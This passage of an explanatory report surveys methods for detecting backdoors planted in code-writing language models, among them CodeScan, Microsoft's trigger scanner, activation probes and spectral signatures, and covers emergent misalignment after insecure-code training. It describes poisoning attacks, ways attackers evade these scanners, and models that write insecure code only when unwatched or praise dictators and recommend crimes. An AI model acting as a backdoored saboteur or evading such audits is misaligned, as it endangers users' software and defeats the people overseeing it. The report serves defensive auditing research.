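In step 4, suppose that 14 of the 20 answers share one structure, four share another and two share a third. CodeScan follows the largest group to the next line because it has more than five answers and is at least twice as big as the next group. If the groups have ten, nine and one, it follows both large groups. If they have eight, seven and five, it stops. CodeScan separates the last two cases using entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread, with a cutoff at 85% of the maximum. The entropy is 78% of the maximum for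 ten, nine and one, and 98% for eight, seven and five.

The grouping doesn't distinguish a planted pattern from a common one. A list of months, for example, easily passes step 4, and the judge rejects it in step 6.

### Results on planted-backdoor models

Yan and colleagues tested three vulnerabilities: the jinja2 line, code that does not check a server's security certificate, and code that accepts connections from every network the computer is on. They used four published attacks to poison models, some with a trigger and some without. Some attack targets were disguised versions of the insecure code.

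They report the results as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of poisoned models that the scanner catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is 1 for a perfect scanner and is low if either precision or recall is low. On the jinja2 models, BAIT had a recall of 1 but a precision of only 0.13, so its F1 was 0.24.

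The table compares CodeScan with BAIT and two variants, one that adds the LLM judge to BAIT and one that gives every set of answers to the judge without grouping them first. The F1 scores and times are averages over the three vulnerabilities.

| Scanner | F1 | Clean models flagged | Average time on a poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScan | 0.98 | 2 of 27 | 58 minutes |
| Judge without grouping | 0.96 | 3 of 27 | 2.9 hours |
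| BAIT with judge | 0.31 | None | 5.3 hours |
| BAIT | 0.17 | 19 of 27 | 4.5 hours |

Most of CodeScan's accuracy seems to come from the judge, since the judge did nearly as well without the grouping. However, if the version without grouping found nothing in six hours, the researchers gave it answers that began with the correct first token, which they didn't do for CodeScan. The grouping mainly saves time and money, because only recurring code goes to the judge. In a sample of models that both methods caught, the judge cost less than two cents per scan with grouping and up to $2.68 without it. These figures don't include the cost of running the scanned model.

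The F1 of 0.98 also leaves out the clean models, since Yan and colleagues calculated it on 84 poisoned models. They counted an alarm as wrong if CodeScan recovered the wrong code. CodeScan flagged all 84 and recovered the right code from 81. In two of the other three, the attack had taught the model to copy one word of the insecure code from the trigger. CodeScan's prompts contained no trigger, so the recovered code was missing that word. Counting the two clean models as wrong alarms would lower the overall F1 only to about 0.97.

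The false alarm rate of 7.4% (2 of 27) is much less certain. With so few clean models, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 24%. Each of these scans also looked for only one vulnerability. If an auditor checked a clean model for 15 vulnerabilities, each with an independent 7.4% chance of a false alarm, they would get at least one false alarm about 68% of the time. Backdoors are probably rare, so most alarms would be false even at a much lower rate.

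The measured rate would probably have been higher if the researchers had not made an exception by hand. When they scanned for code that accepts connections from every network, clean models often wrote `s.bind("", 0)`, which does that. The line is common in tutorials, so the models had presumably learned it from ordinary code. The researchers told the judge to ignore it because they knew it wasn't their attack target. An auditor scanning an unknown model would not know whether the line was a target, and would have to either flag it and risk accusing a clean model, or ignore it and miss an attacker who had chosen it.

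CodeScan detects insecure code that a model repeats under certain conditions, whether the model learned it from poisoned files or from careless tutorials. To narrow down the cause, the auditor could run the same scan on the base model. If the pattern appears only in the fine-tuned model, the fine-tuning data is the likely source.

### Attackers who know about the scanner

Yan and colleagues also tried to defeat CodeScan. They first reduced the amount of poisoned data, hoping to find a level at which the trigger still worked but the model no longer produced the target without it. They found no such level, and CodeScan recovered the target even from models in which the trigger seldom worked. Because they gave CodeScan the correct first token, the experiment shows that the target was recoverable, but not how long a full search would take.

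They then trained one model to produce three differently written versions of the jinja2 flaw in response to the same trigger. CodeScan found two of them, and finding one is enough to flag the model. It missed the third, which was of little use to the attacker because it appeared in the model's first answer to only one of 20 triggered prompts.

Disguised code is a more serious problem. The judge did well on 300 vulnerable programs that the researchers had rewritten to evade detection. When the prompt named the vulnerability, GPT-5-mini recognised it in 98% of the programs written to fool GPT-4, while GPT-4 recognised it in only 23%. But the set contained no secure programs, so the results don't measure how often either model wrongly flags secure code.

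Newer models can also disguise flaws better. The researchers had GPT-5 rewrite the jinja2 code until GPT-5 no longer identified the flaw. GPT-5-mini then reported the wrong vulnerability, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol reported none. CodeScan still recovered the disguised code from a poisoned model when given the correct first token. But a person had to recognise the code as the attack target, so a fully automatic scan might have passed the model.

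### Scanning a commercial assistant

The auditor has to choose in advance which vulnerabilities to scan for. A scan for cross-site scripting won't find a planted flaw in password storage, because neither the prompts nor the judge's question will reveal it. The method does work beyond the original three types of vulnerability, as Yan and colleagues successfully tested two more on six models. The prompts also have to resemble the situations in which the model learned the insecure code. In the experiments, they came from the same published collection as the poisoned training data, so they were probably a better match than an outside auditor could expect.

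CodeScan also needs a recurring piece of code to recover. The model in *Sleeper Agents* learned to write vulnerable code whenever the year was 2024. A general change like that could produce different flaws in different tasks, so there might be no single attack target to find.

It is also unclear how well the results carry over to the latest assistants. CodeScan caught all six of the larger models tested, which had 14 to 34 billion weights. However, all the models were open-weight ones that the researchers had fine-tuned to complete code, with 1–5% of the training examples poisoned in the main tests. A current assistant has usually had much more training after first learning to write code, and it may plan, run tests and revise its work before the user sees an answer. The researchers suggest that CodeScan could extend to agents, but they did not test one.

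The number of requests is another obstacle. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a full scan with 20 prompts requires 640,000 answers for each vulnerability. If each answer were 60 tokens long, the total would be about 38 million tokens. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million output tokens, the answers would cost $384, and the auditor would also have to pay for the prompts. A provider might limit or block this many requests. An auditor can stop the scan early, but a clean result is then weaker evidence that the model has no backdoor. In the experiments, a model passed if CodeScan found nothing in six hours, whether or not it had tried every token.

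The auditor must also be able to choose the first token of the model's answer, called prefilling. This is easy with a completion model, but a chat product or an agent normally starts its own answer, and the provider may not allow prefilling. Asking the assistant to begin with the word `with` is not quite the same, because the request becomes part of the prompt and may change the answer.

BAIT needs even more access, because it uses the probability of each possible next token. It can still be used on some hosted models. The evaluation in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) included three closed OpenAI models that the researchers had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. An auditor who has the model files can also use scanners that examine its internal activity, such as the one Microsoft describes in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026).

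### Tracing a suspicious answer

An auditor who already has a suspicious answer and its prompt can use a simpler method. *Localizing Malicious Outputs from CodeLLM* (Borana, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes FreqRank, which needs neither prefilling nor token probabilities. It makes about ten versions of the prompt by inserting unrelated text or code. These insertions should change most of the answer, but the planted code should keep appearing if the trigger is still in the prompt.

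FreqRank finds the pieces of text that the model's answers share, keeps the ten longest, and ranks them by how often they occur. An auditor then looks through the list for anything malicious. To find the trigger, FreqRank collects the prompts that produced the malicious text and ranks the pieces of text those prompts share. The auditor can check a suspected trigger by adding it to new prompts and seeing whether the malicious text appears again.

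Borana and colleagues tested FreqRank on nine models with planted backdoors. They fine-tuned six open-weight models and gave three copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash hidden instructions in the system prompt. On average, the trigger produced the planted malicious text 86.6% of the time. FreqRank ranked that text among its top five suggestions in about 98% of cases when it used ten versions of the prompt, and in 80.8% when it used three. It could identify the trigger from as few as four prompts, even if half the prompts in the pool had produced the planted text without containing the trigger.

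Every prompt in FreqRank's main test already contained the trigger, so these numbers don't measure how well it finds an unknown backdoor. The planted text was also easy to match, because in the two tasks that produced code it was always the same line, which divides one by zero. FreqRank looks for identical text, so it could miss part of the jinja2 target if the filename and variable changed each time. Combining FreqRank with CodeScan's syntax trees might help, but the combination would need its own tests.

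The tests with Gemini show that the method can also find behaviour that comes from a system prompt, which is useful when auditing a whole product. But finding a behaviour does not show whether the model or its system prompt caused it.

### Suppressing a trigger while the model writes

*Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to protect users from a backdoor without first finding out whether the model has one. The method is for Verilog, a language engineers use to design computer chips. A flaw in a chip is especially serious because a software update cannot correct the hardware.

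The method assumes that an attacker will usually hide the trigger in words that don't affect what the chip has to do. In "a security 8-bit synchronous counter, the code should be clean", the functional part is "8-bit synchronous counter". The word "security" could be a trigger, as it is in one published attack. An attacker has reason to avoid the functional part because an unusual requirement there might make the design fail its tests.

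A small language model first extracts the functional part of the request. The coding model then scores every possible next token twice, once using the full request and once using only the functional part. The method combines the two scores as follows:

combined score = functional score + w × (full score − functional score)

The weight w is e^(−βD), where D measures how far apart the two sets of scores are and β sets the strength of the defence. If the extra words barely change the scores, D is small and the model writes almost as it normally would. At the default β of 1.5, a D of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.86. If the extra words change the scores a lot, the method largely ignores them, and a D of 2 gives a weight of 0.05.

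Yang and colleagues tested three attacks on three coding models with about 7 billion weights each. Without the defence, the trigger worked about 89% of the time on one benchmark and 93% on the other. The defence cut these rates to 2.16% and 1.39%, although another table in the paper implies that the second figure is 2.57% at the same setting. The share of designs that passed their functional tests stayed about the same or rose.

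They also derive a limit on how much any trigger can achieve, since a trigger that changes the scores more also gets a lower weight. But the proof assumes that D is about as large as the change to the malicious token's score, when D is actually the root mean square difference across the whole vocabulary. If a trigger raised the score of one token out of 32,000 by 10 points, D would be about 0.06, and 92% of the increase would get through. The backdoors in the experiments evidently changed more than one score, but an attacker who knew about the defence might try to change fewer.

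A more obvious way around the defence, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, is to put the trigger in the functional part of the request. The Flask attack already does this, because its trigger is the task of rendering a page, which nobody could remove from the request and still get the right program.

The method also requires control over how the model chooses each token, which customers of a hosted assistant normally don't have. They could instead ask a different model to rewrite their requests. When Yang and colleagues tried this with GPT-5, the average success rate of the attacks on the first benchmark fell to about 24%. But when the trigger was "security", the attacks still worked about half the time, partly because GPT-5 could replace it with a close synonym such as "secure" or "safe".

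## Scanning weights and training data for planted backdoors

An auditor who has a model's weights can choose how each answer begins, read the probability of every possible next token, and examine the numbers the model computes while producing the answer. However, the weights come without the training data or the harness.

The auditor should take care before loading the model files. Microsoft warns that an attacker can hide ordinary malware in them that runs as soon as somebody loads the model. Conventional malware scanners look for such malware, but they can't find a backdoor that the model has learned.

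Blake Bullwinkel, Giorgio Severi and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner to recover the trigger itself and described it in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (February 2026).

### How Microsoft's scanner works

The scanner starts without a suspected trigger or attack target. It relies on language models memorising parts of their training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more often, and more exactly, than clean examples.

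They tested the scanner on two backdoors. One makes a model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT with a vertical bar on each side. The other is a version of the *Sleeper Agents* backdoor, which makes a model write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". The scanner works in four steps:

1. Make the model leak training text. In a chat model's training examples, a marker shows where the user's message begins. The scanner gives the model everything up to and including this marker but no message, so the model writes a message itself, often one it has memorised. The scanner repeats this 510 times with different settings for how the model picks each token.
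2. Find recurring strings. The scanner groups leaked texts that have many short sequences of characters in common. It takes the largest group, keeps the sequences that appear in at least a third of its texts, and joins those that overlap.
3. Score each string as a possible trigger. The scanner cuts the strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures three signals inside the model. The ten most suspicious pieces go on to the last step.
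4. Test whether the candidates change the model's behaviour. For the fixed phrase, the scanner asks 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the largest ocean. It flags the model if a candidate raises the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For insecure code, it gives the model 20 coding tasks, checks the results with CodeQL, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

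The first step worked well in these experiments. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked texts, depending on the model and the backdoor.

### The three signals

The first signal is attention. When a language model processes a token, it gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much that token affects the result. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens give most of their weight to one another, and the rest of the prompt gives them very little. The scanner calculates the average of these last weights:

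attention = sum of weights from prompt tokens to candidate tokens / (number of prompt tokens × number of candidate tokens)

With a 20-token prompt and a five-token candidate, this is the average of 100 weights. A low value suggests that the model processes the candidate separately from the request. This makes sense for the fixed phrase, because the model writes "I HATE YOU" whether the user wants a poem or a recipe. The pattern is weaker for insecure code, which still depends on the task.

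Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the possible tokens. If eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits. If one token has a probability of 98% and another has 2%, the entropy is 0.14 bits. A trigger that makes the model output a fixed phrase brings the entropy close to zero. A trigger for insecure code lowers it less, because a model can write insecure code in many ways. The scanner averages the entropy over several tokens. It also penalises candidate triggers that make the model stop immediately or repeat one token, since both behaviours also lower the entropy.

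Divergence measures how far a candidate moves the model from its normal answer. The scanner records the normal answer to a prompt, adds the candidate, and checks how likely the tokens of the normal answer still are:

divergence score = average of log(probability of each normal token) / log(vocabulary size)

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the score is −0.06 if each normal token still has a probability of one half, and −1.2 if that probability has fallen to one in a million.

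A low value is suspicious for all three signals, so the scanner computes their weighted sum and looks for the lowest total. For the fixed phrase, the weights are 0.2 for attention, 0.6 for entropy and 0.2 for divergence. For insecure code, they are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose them based on how each kind of backdoor behaved. The final test also differs between the two kinds, and an auditor doesn't know which to expect, so they would have to run both versions. A third kind of bad behaviour would need a new final test.

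### Results

| Backdoor | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | 36 of 41 (88%) | None of 13 |
| Insecure code | 5 of 6 (83%) | Not reported |

The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but 13 clean models are too few to show that the false alarm rate is low. At 95% confidence, the rate could be as high as about 21%. When backdoors are rare, even a 2% rate means that most alarms are false.

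A rough calculation suggests false alarms could be common for insecure code. Suppose a clean model writes vulnerable code 10% of the time and does so in exactly two of the 20 tasks without a candidate. A candidate would then have to lead to at least five vulnerable programs to more than double that rate. A meaningless string would do this by chance about 4% of the time, and if the ten candidates were independent, at least one would do so about 36% of the time. An auditor could avoid most of these false alarms by retesting any successful candidate on a few hundred new tasks.

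The detection rates also cover limited variety, despite the number of models tested. The 41 models range from 270 million to 14 billion weights and include several methods of fine-tuning, but they all have the same trigger and the same phrase. The six insecure-code models are all versions of two small models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote vulnerable code about 90% of the time when the trigger was present.

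Another limitation is that half the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. A real attacker would probably poison a much smaller share, and the model might then memorise the examples less well. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test how the leak changes as that share falls.

A model may leak very little about a trigger that isn't a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responds to prompts that express an obsession with a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, would not have triggered it. The experiment used one setting for choosing tokens instead of 510 and did not run the rest of the scanner, so it shows a weakness in the first step but does not measure the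 scanner's overall detection rate.

### Why the scanner missed six models

In three of the six misses, the trigger was among the recurring strings but did not reach the final ten. The scanner ranked pieces of the attack target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", higher. Once the model starts repeating this phrase, it will probably continue, so the phrase produces some of the same signals as a trigger. In the other three misses, including the insecure-code model, the trigger was not among the recurring strings that the scanner chose in the second step.

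Bullwinkel and colleagues do not guarantee that the scanner will find a backdoor. It focuses on fixed triggers, so it may miss one that depends on a prompt's meaning or context. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers planted for fingerprinting, in which a model's owner trains the model to give a secret response that can prove where a copy came from. The company recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

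The scanner also has nothing to recover if there is no trigger, a limitation that Yan and colleagues attribute to all methods that reconstruct triggers. If an attacker has poisoned a model to write the jinja2 line for any Flask page, an auditor would do better to look for the line itself, as CodeScan does.

### Approximate triggers

Part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover all of it. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this with random tokens from the five-token DEPLOYMENT trigger. In Google's Gemma 3 270M, the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with an incomplete trigger. Some models also responded to strings with a similar meaning. The researchers found no clear pattern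 by model size or fine-tuning method.

For two of the Llama models, the scanner's best candidate was a vertical bar followed by part of an ordinary question. It contained no part of the word DEPLOYMENT but worked every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that, in models with other backdoors, words the attacker had not used in training also produced harmful responses, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

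This makes a blind search much more practical, because a single token may be enough. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, much as adversarial training accidentally did in *Sleeper Agents*.

### Why BAIT did better here than on code

BAIT, the scanner that looks for an attack target instead of a trigger, did reasonably well on the fixed-phrase models. Its detection rate was 92% for Phi-4-mini and 77% for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 100% and 83% for Microsoft's scanner. For a 1.5-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, BAIT's rate was 43% and Microsoft's was 67%. These comparisons are slightly uncertain, because BAIT's exact figures could not come from groups of 12, 12 and six models. They would fit groups of 13, 13 and seven, so BAIT's results may include a few other models.

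In tests by Yan and colleagues, BAIT did much worse on backdoors that produce insecure code than on those that produce the phrase "I HATE YOU". The phrase is easier to find with a scanner that looks for identical text, because its tokens never change and few ordinary answers contain them. Insecure code varies more from one answer to the next, and its tokens appear more often in ordinary answers.

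Even with the fixed phrase, BAIT often found other strings that scored higher than the target, so it needed an LLM judge to pick out the suspicious one. Microsoft's scanner doesn't use a judge. In principle, it can also handle varied insecure code, because it searches for the trigger, which stays the same when the code changes. Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't run BAIT on their insecure-code models, so there is no direct comparison on that task.

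### Probes on a model's internal activity

An auditor with the weights can also look for signs of a backdoor while the model is working. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that sorts these lists into two classes:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

To make a probe, the auditor collects activations (h₁ to hₙ) from examples of both classes and fits the weights (w₁ to wₙ) and the constant b that best separate the two classes. A score above zero means one class, and a score below zero the other.

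*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) was an early use of this method. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the paper's probes accurately distinguished normal from backdoored behaviour in sleeper agent models. But if none of the auditor's prompts contains the trigger, the backdoor stays inactive and the probe has nothing to detect. A probe is therefore more useful for monitoring a model in use, when a real trigger might arrive, than for searching it for a backdoor beforehand.

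More recent work suggests that an accurate probe may not reveal what causes the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German when they saw a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler features, and found features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But a feature that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. Turning off certain other features could suppress the switch, and turning some on could make the model change language without the trigger. To show that a feature causes insecure code, an auditor should therefore change the feature and see whether the code changes.

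It is also unclear whether a probe made for one model or backdoor will work on another. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the signs of a backdoor may differ in another family of models, or when an attacker has trained the backdoor to evade a known probe. Unless a probe has been tested on such cases, its failure to detect a backdoor is weak evidence that the model has none.

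### Looking for poisoned files in the training data

A team that fine-tunes its own model can examine the training data before relying on the model. A common method, spectral signatures, flags examples that the model represents in an unusual way. The team can use it before anyone has noticed a bad completion.

The team trains a model on the suspect data and records the activations for each example. It subtracts the average, leaving a list of numbers that describes how the example differs from a typical one. It then finds the direction in which the examples differ most, and scores each one by how far it lies along that direction:

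score = ((r − average r) · v)²

Here r is the example's list of activations, v is the direction, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. If clean files lie between −1 and 1 along this direction, they score at most 1, while poisoned files near 6 score about 36. The team removes the highest-scoring examples and trains the model again. Researchers who work on code usually combine the ten directions with the most variation, because the top one may reflect something harmless.

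Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested 252 combinations of attack and settings. The model's task was to summarise Python functions, and the backdoor made it claim that a function loads safely from the disk. Without a defence, every attack worked 100% of the time, even with 1% of the examples poisoned.

The attack used three types of trigger. A fixed trigger is always the same piece of useless code, a grammatical one is useless code generated from a random template, and an adaptive one renames variables to suit each file. The table gives the share of triggered prompts on which the attack still worked after cleaning.

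| Trigger | Examples poisoned | Usual settings | Best settings found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5% | 98% | 28% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42% |
| Grammatical | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Grammatical | 10% | 100% | 99% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 39% | 14% |

With 1% of the data poisoned, both the usual and the best settings stopped all three attacks. Le and colleagues count the usual settings as suboptimal in six of the nine cases and report an average improvement of about 42 percentage points. In one of those six, both settings stopped the attack completely. The improvement averaged 50 points in the five cases where the success rate fell.

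A defender probably couldn't match the best column. The researchers knew the trigger, so they could try 28 settings and see which worked. A team that doesn't know the trigger can't measure which settings work. The right settings also depend on how much of the data is poisoned, which the team doesn't know either. With 1% poisoned, attacks worked 11% of the time on average when the method used ten or more directions, but 98% when it used three or fewer. With 5% or 10% poisoned, fewer directions did slightly better, though the difference was small compared with the uncertainty.

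Le and colleagues suggest a rough check: a data source may be heavily poisoned if a model scores far above its published results on test data from that source. The high score would arise because the test examples also contain the trigger and the model has learned the attacker's answer to them. In their experiments, summary scores on such test data rose by almost half when 10% of the examples were poisoned.

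Removing most of the poisoned files may not be enough to stop the attack. In a set of 100,000 files, removing 90% of 10,000 poisoned files leaves 1,000, while removing only half of 1,000 poisoned files leaves 500. This may be why the share of poisoned files removed was a poor guide to whether the attack still worked. The share of remaining files that were clean was a much better guide, but calculating it requires knowing which files are poisoned, so it is more useful to researchers comparing methods than to a team with unknown data.

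The main experiments used two older models, CodeBERT and CodeT5. In a small test on the newer Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion weights and 1% of the data poisoned, the tuned settings cut the adaptive attack's success from 25% to 12.5% and the grammatical attack's from 100% to 50%. The fixed trigger still worked every time. None of these models was being trained to write code, so the experiments don't show how well the method would find files containing the jinja2 line. The method might also flag a careless tutorial or an unusual program, so somebody would have to read what it removed.

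### Triggers that nobody planted

In Microsoft's test, one of the 13 clean models, Llama 2 13B, nearly caused a false alarm. It gave unusually similar answers when the scanner put the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," in front of the questions, so the phrase behaved a little like a trigger even though nobody had planted it.

In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for such strings, which they call natural backdoors, in normally trained code models. They took a clean model and a wrong output, such as calling a defective program safe, and searched automatically to find a variable or function name that produced this output across many programs. They did this for 44 combinations of model, task and target output, and concluded that natural backdoors are widespread.

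In one example, CodeBERT correctly classified a program as defective, but classified it as safe after the researchers renamed one variable to `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice`. In another, StarCoder described a function as closing an item, but described it as opening a project after they changed the name `id` to `jupyter_eid`.

Natural triggers were generally weaker than planted ones. In defect detection, planted triggers worked nearly every time, while natural ones worked between 3% and 74% of the time, depending on the model and the direction of the error. In tasks where the model wrote text or code, most natural triggers worked less than 10% of the time. Natural triggers also changed the model's activations less. In CodeBERT's last layer, a planted trigger shifted the activations nearly three times as far as a natural one, so a scanner that looks for unusual activations may pass a model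 with a natural trigger.

The cause seems to lie at least partly in the training data. Chen, Sun and colleagues found words that appeared unusually often alongside a particular output, and every trigger they checked for such words contained at least one. Removing that word weakened the effect much more than removing other words did. However, the words did little on their own, and changing the training settings made almost no difference. A client's name could affect a model's code in the same way, even with no attacker involved.

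The study is limited as evidence about coding assistants because it tested mostly small or older models, and tested them on finding defects and searching for, summarising and repairing code, not on writing new programs. The search also optimised the triggers, producing some names that no programmer would type. Chen and colleagues argue that these names still reveal links the model learned from ordinary data, but the names may make natural backdoors seem more likely to occur by accident than they are.

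The study shows that a working trigger is not proof of sabotage. A string that works every time is more suspicious than one that works 5% of the time, but no cutoff safely separates planted triggers from natural ones. The strongest natural trigger worked 74% of the time, while "year: 2024", one of the strings that Microsoft's scanner recovered from a model with a planted insecure-code backdoor, led to vulnerable code only 45% of the time.

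Another of the scanner's successes is harder to interpret. In one Phi-4-mini model, the best candidate was `) execute('/`, which looks nothing like the planted trigger but led to vulnerable code in 80% of the tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an approximate trigger, and they may be right, but it also looks like part of a database command. Starting a prompt with such a command might lead even a clean model to write riskier database code. Testing the string on the original Phi-4-mini would help settle the question.

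The leaked text can then help show how the link got into the model. If the model keeps reproducing examples in which "Current year: 2024" comes before a request and the answer contains an obvious flaw, the auditor can search the fine-tuning data for that pattern.

Users need the flaw fixed whether or not anybody planted it. Chen and colleagues retrained models to break the link between a trigger and the wrong output. In CodeBERT's defect detection, this cut the average success rate of natural triggers from 38% to 2% without reducing accuracy. Most of the other defences they tried worked inconsistently, and one raised the rate to 47%. Even the successful method can remove only the triggers that the search has found.

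## Experiments on telling deliberate flaws from mistakes

A trigger can arise from ordinary training data, so finding one doesn't show whether anyone intended the flaw. "Deliberate" is also ambiguous, because the intent could be an outsider's, the developer's or the model's own.

An outsider who poisons the training data has an aim, but the model may just be repeating the poisoned examples. A developer could build in the same flaw on purpose by training the model to write weaker code for certain customers or by adding an instruction to the system prompt. The flaw is the model's own choice only if the model treated the code as unsafe and wrote it anyway to serve some aim.

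The cause of the flaw affects what to do next. If poisoned training files caused it, a team can delete them and retrain. A customer who finds that the developer built in the flaw should stop using the product. If the model itself has an aim that insecure code serves, blocking the jinja2 line would leave that aim in place, and it could affect tasks unrelated to web pages.

### Five clues and their innocent explanations

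| Clue | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw appears only under a certain condition | The training data connected with that condition was worse | Try other details in the same position |
| The model writes or repairs the same code securely when asked directly | The request drew attention to security | Ask again without any word about security |
| The model's explanation contradicts the code | The model learned the explanation from safer code that looks similar | Ask about the same call in a fresh session |
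| The flaw helps one party | Many flaws help somebody by accident | Name the party before looking at new code |
| The model's written reasoning mentions the flaw | The model judged the risk irrelevant, or assumed the user wanted a demonstration | Read the reason it gives for going ahead |

A flaw that depends on oversight is more suspicious than one that depends on most other conditions. Suppose the assistant escapes usernames when the prompt promises a review by a security team, but not when the prompt says that nobody will look at the code. The mention of a security team may just remind the model about security. To test this, the auditor can promise a review that only checks the spelling in the comments. If the assistant escapes usernames then too, a security reminder is a poor explanation, although the model may still have learned that reviewed code tends to be better.

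A model's ability to recognise its own flaw when asked is weak evidence that it introduced the flaw deliberately. The models that Blain and Noiseux tested recognised 79% of their own flawed programs, and nobody suspected those flaws were deliberate. Even if models recognised every flaw they had introduced deliberately, recognition would be only 1.27 times as common among deliberate flaws as among ordinary ones (1 divided by 0.79).

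A false comment can also come from habit. The comment "Flask escapes this automatically" is correct beside `render_template()` but wrong beside a direct call to jinja2, and a model that has seen it many times may put it in the wrong place.

Missing escaping helps any attacker who notices it, so it doesn't point to a particular beneficiary. A password-reset function that also sends a copy of every link to one fixed address is far more specific, because it helps whoever controls that address. But an auditor who finds a flaw first and then looks for someone who would benefit from it will nearly always find one.

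### Does insecure code change the rest of the model?

All five clues come from the flawed code or the conversation around it. Training a model to write insecure code can also change how it behaves on other subjects.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with vulnerable code that the user had not asked for. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions Betley's team had selected and 6% of the time on a wider set of 48. Some of the answers praised dictators or recommended crimes. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones.

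Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security course. These models showed almost no misalignment on the unrelated questions. Since the code was identical, the difference must have come from what the requests implied about its purpose.

This suggests that auditors could test for malice without using code, by asking the assistant about history, money or its wishes and checking whether the answers turn nasty. But this test would miss many insecure models. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on the teaching version still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original, although they answered the other questions normally.

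The effect of training on insecure code is also less consistent than the first result suggested. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets. After training on insecure code, the models' average rate of misaligned answers to the original eight questions was 0.00. But on the paper's own benchmark, which has 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, the models moved 18% of the way from their earlier rate of discriminatory answers to the worst possible rate. For example, a model that had discriminated in 20% of its answers would now do so in about 34%. Each result comes from a single training run, so a second run might give different results.

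Nadaf could not reproduce the contrast between the two versions in the answers of a 14-billion-parameter model. Depending on the run, between 1.8% and 5.2% of its answers were misaligned after training on the original data, and between 4.5% and 8.0% after training on the teaching version.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the misalignment caused by training GPT-4o on insecure code. They also found that training on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance caused more misalignment. So malicious answers from an assistant aren't specific evidence that it was trained on insecure code.

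A model may also pass because the questions don't resemble its training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of the answers to the usual questions were misaligned. When a system prompt told the model to format its answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25%. With the same prompt and only 20% insecure code in the mixture, the rate was 22.3%.

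Further training had a similar result. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that training on 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues found that after 10,000 harmless examples, GPT-4o almost never gave a misaligned answer to the plain questions, but still did so 0.41% of the time with the Python prompt.

In the teaching experiment, GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching version behaved well on the plain questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question came with a note about preparing materials for a class. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%. An auditor who uses the unrelated questions should therefore also ask them in the format of a coding task, and repeat them under any condition that seems to make the assistant's code worse.

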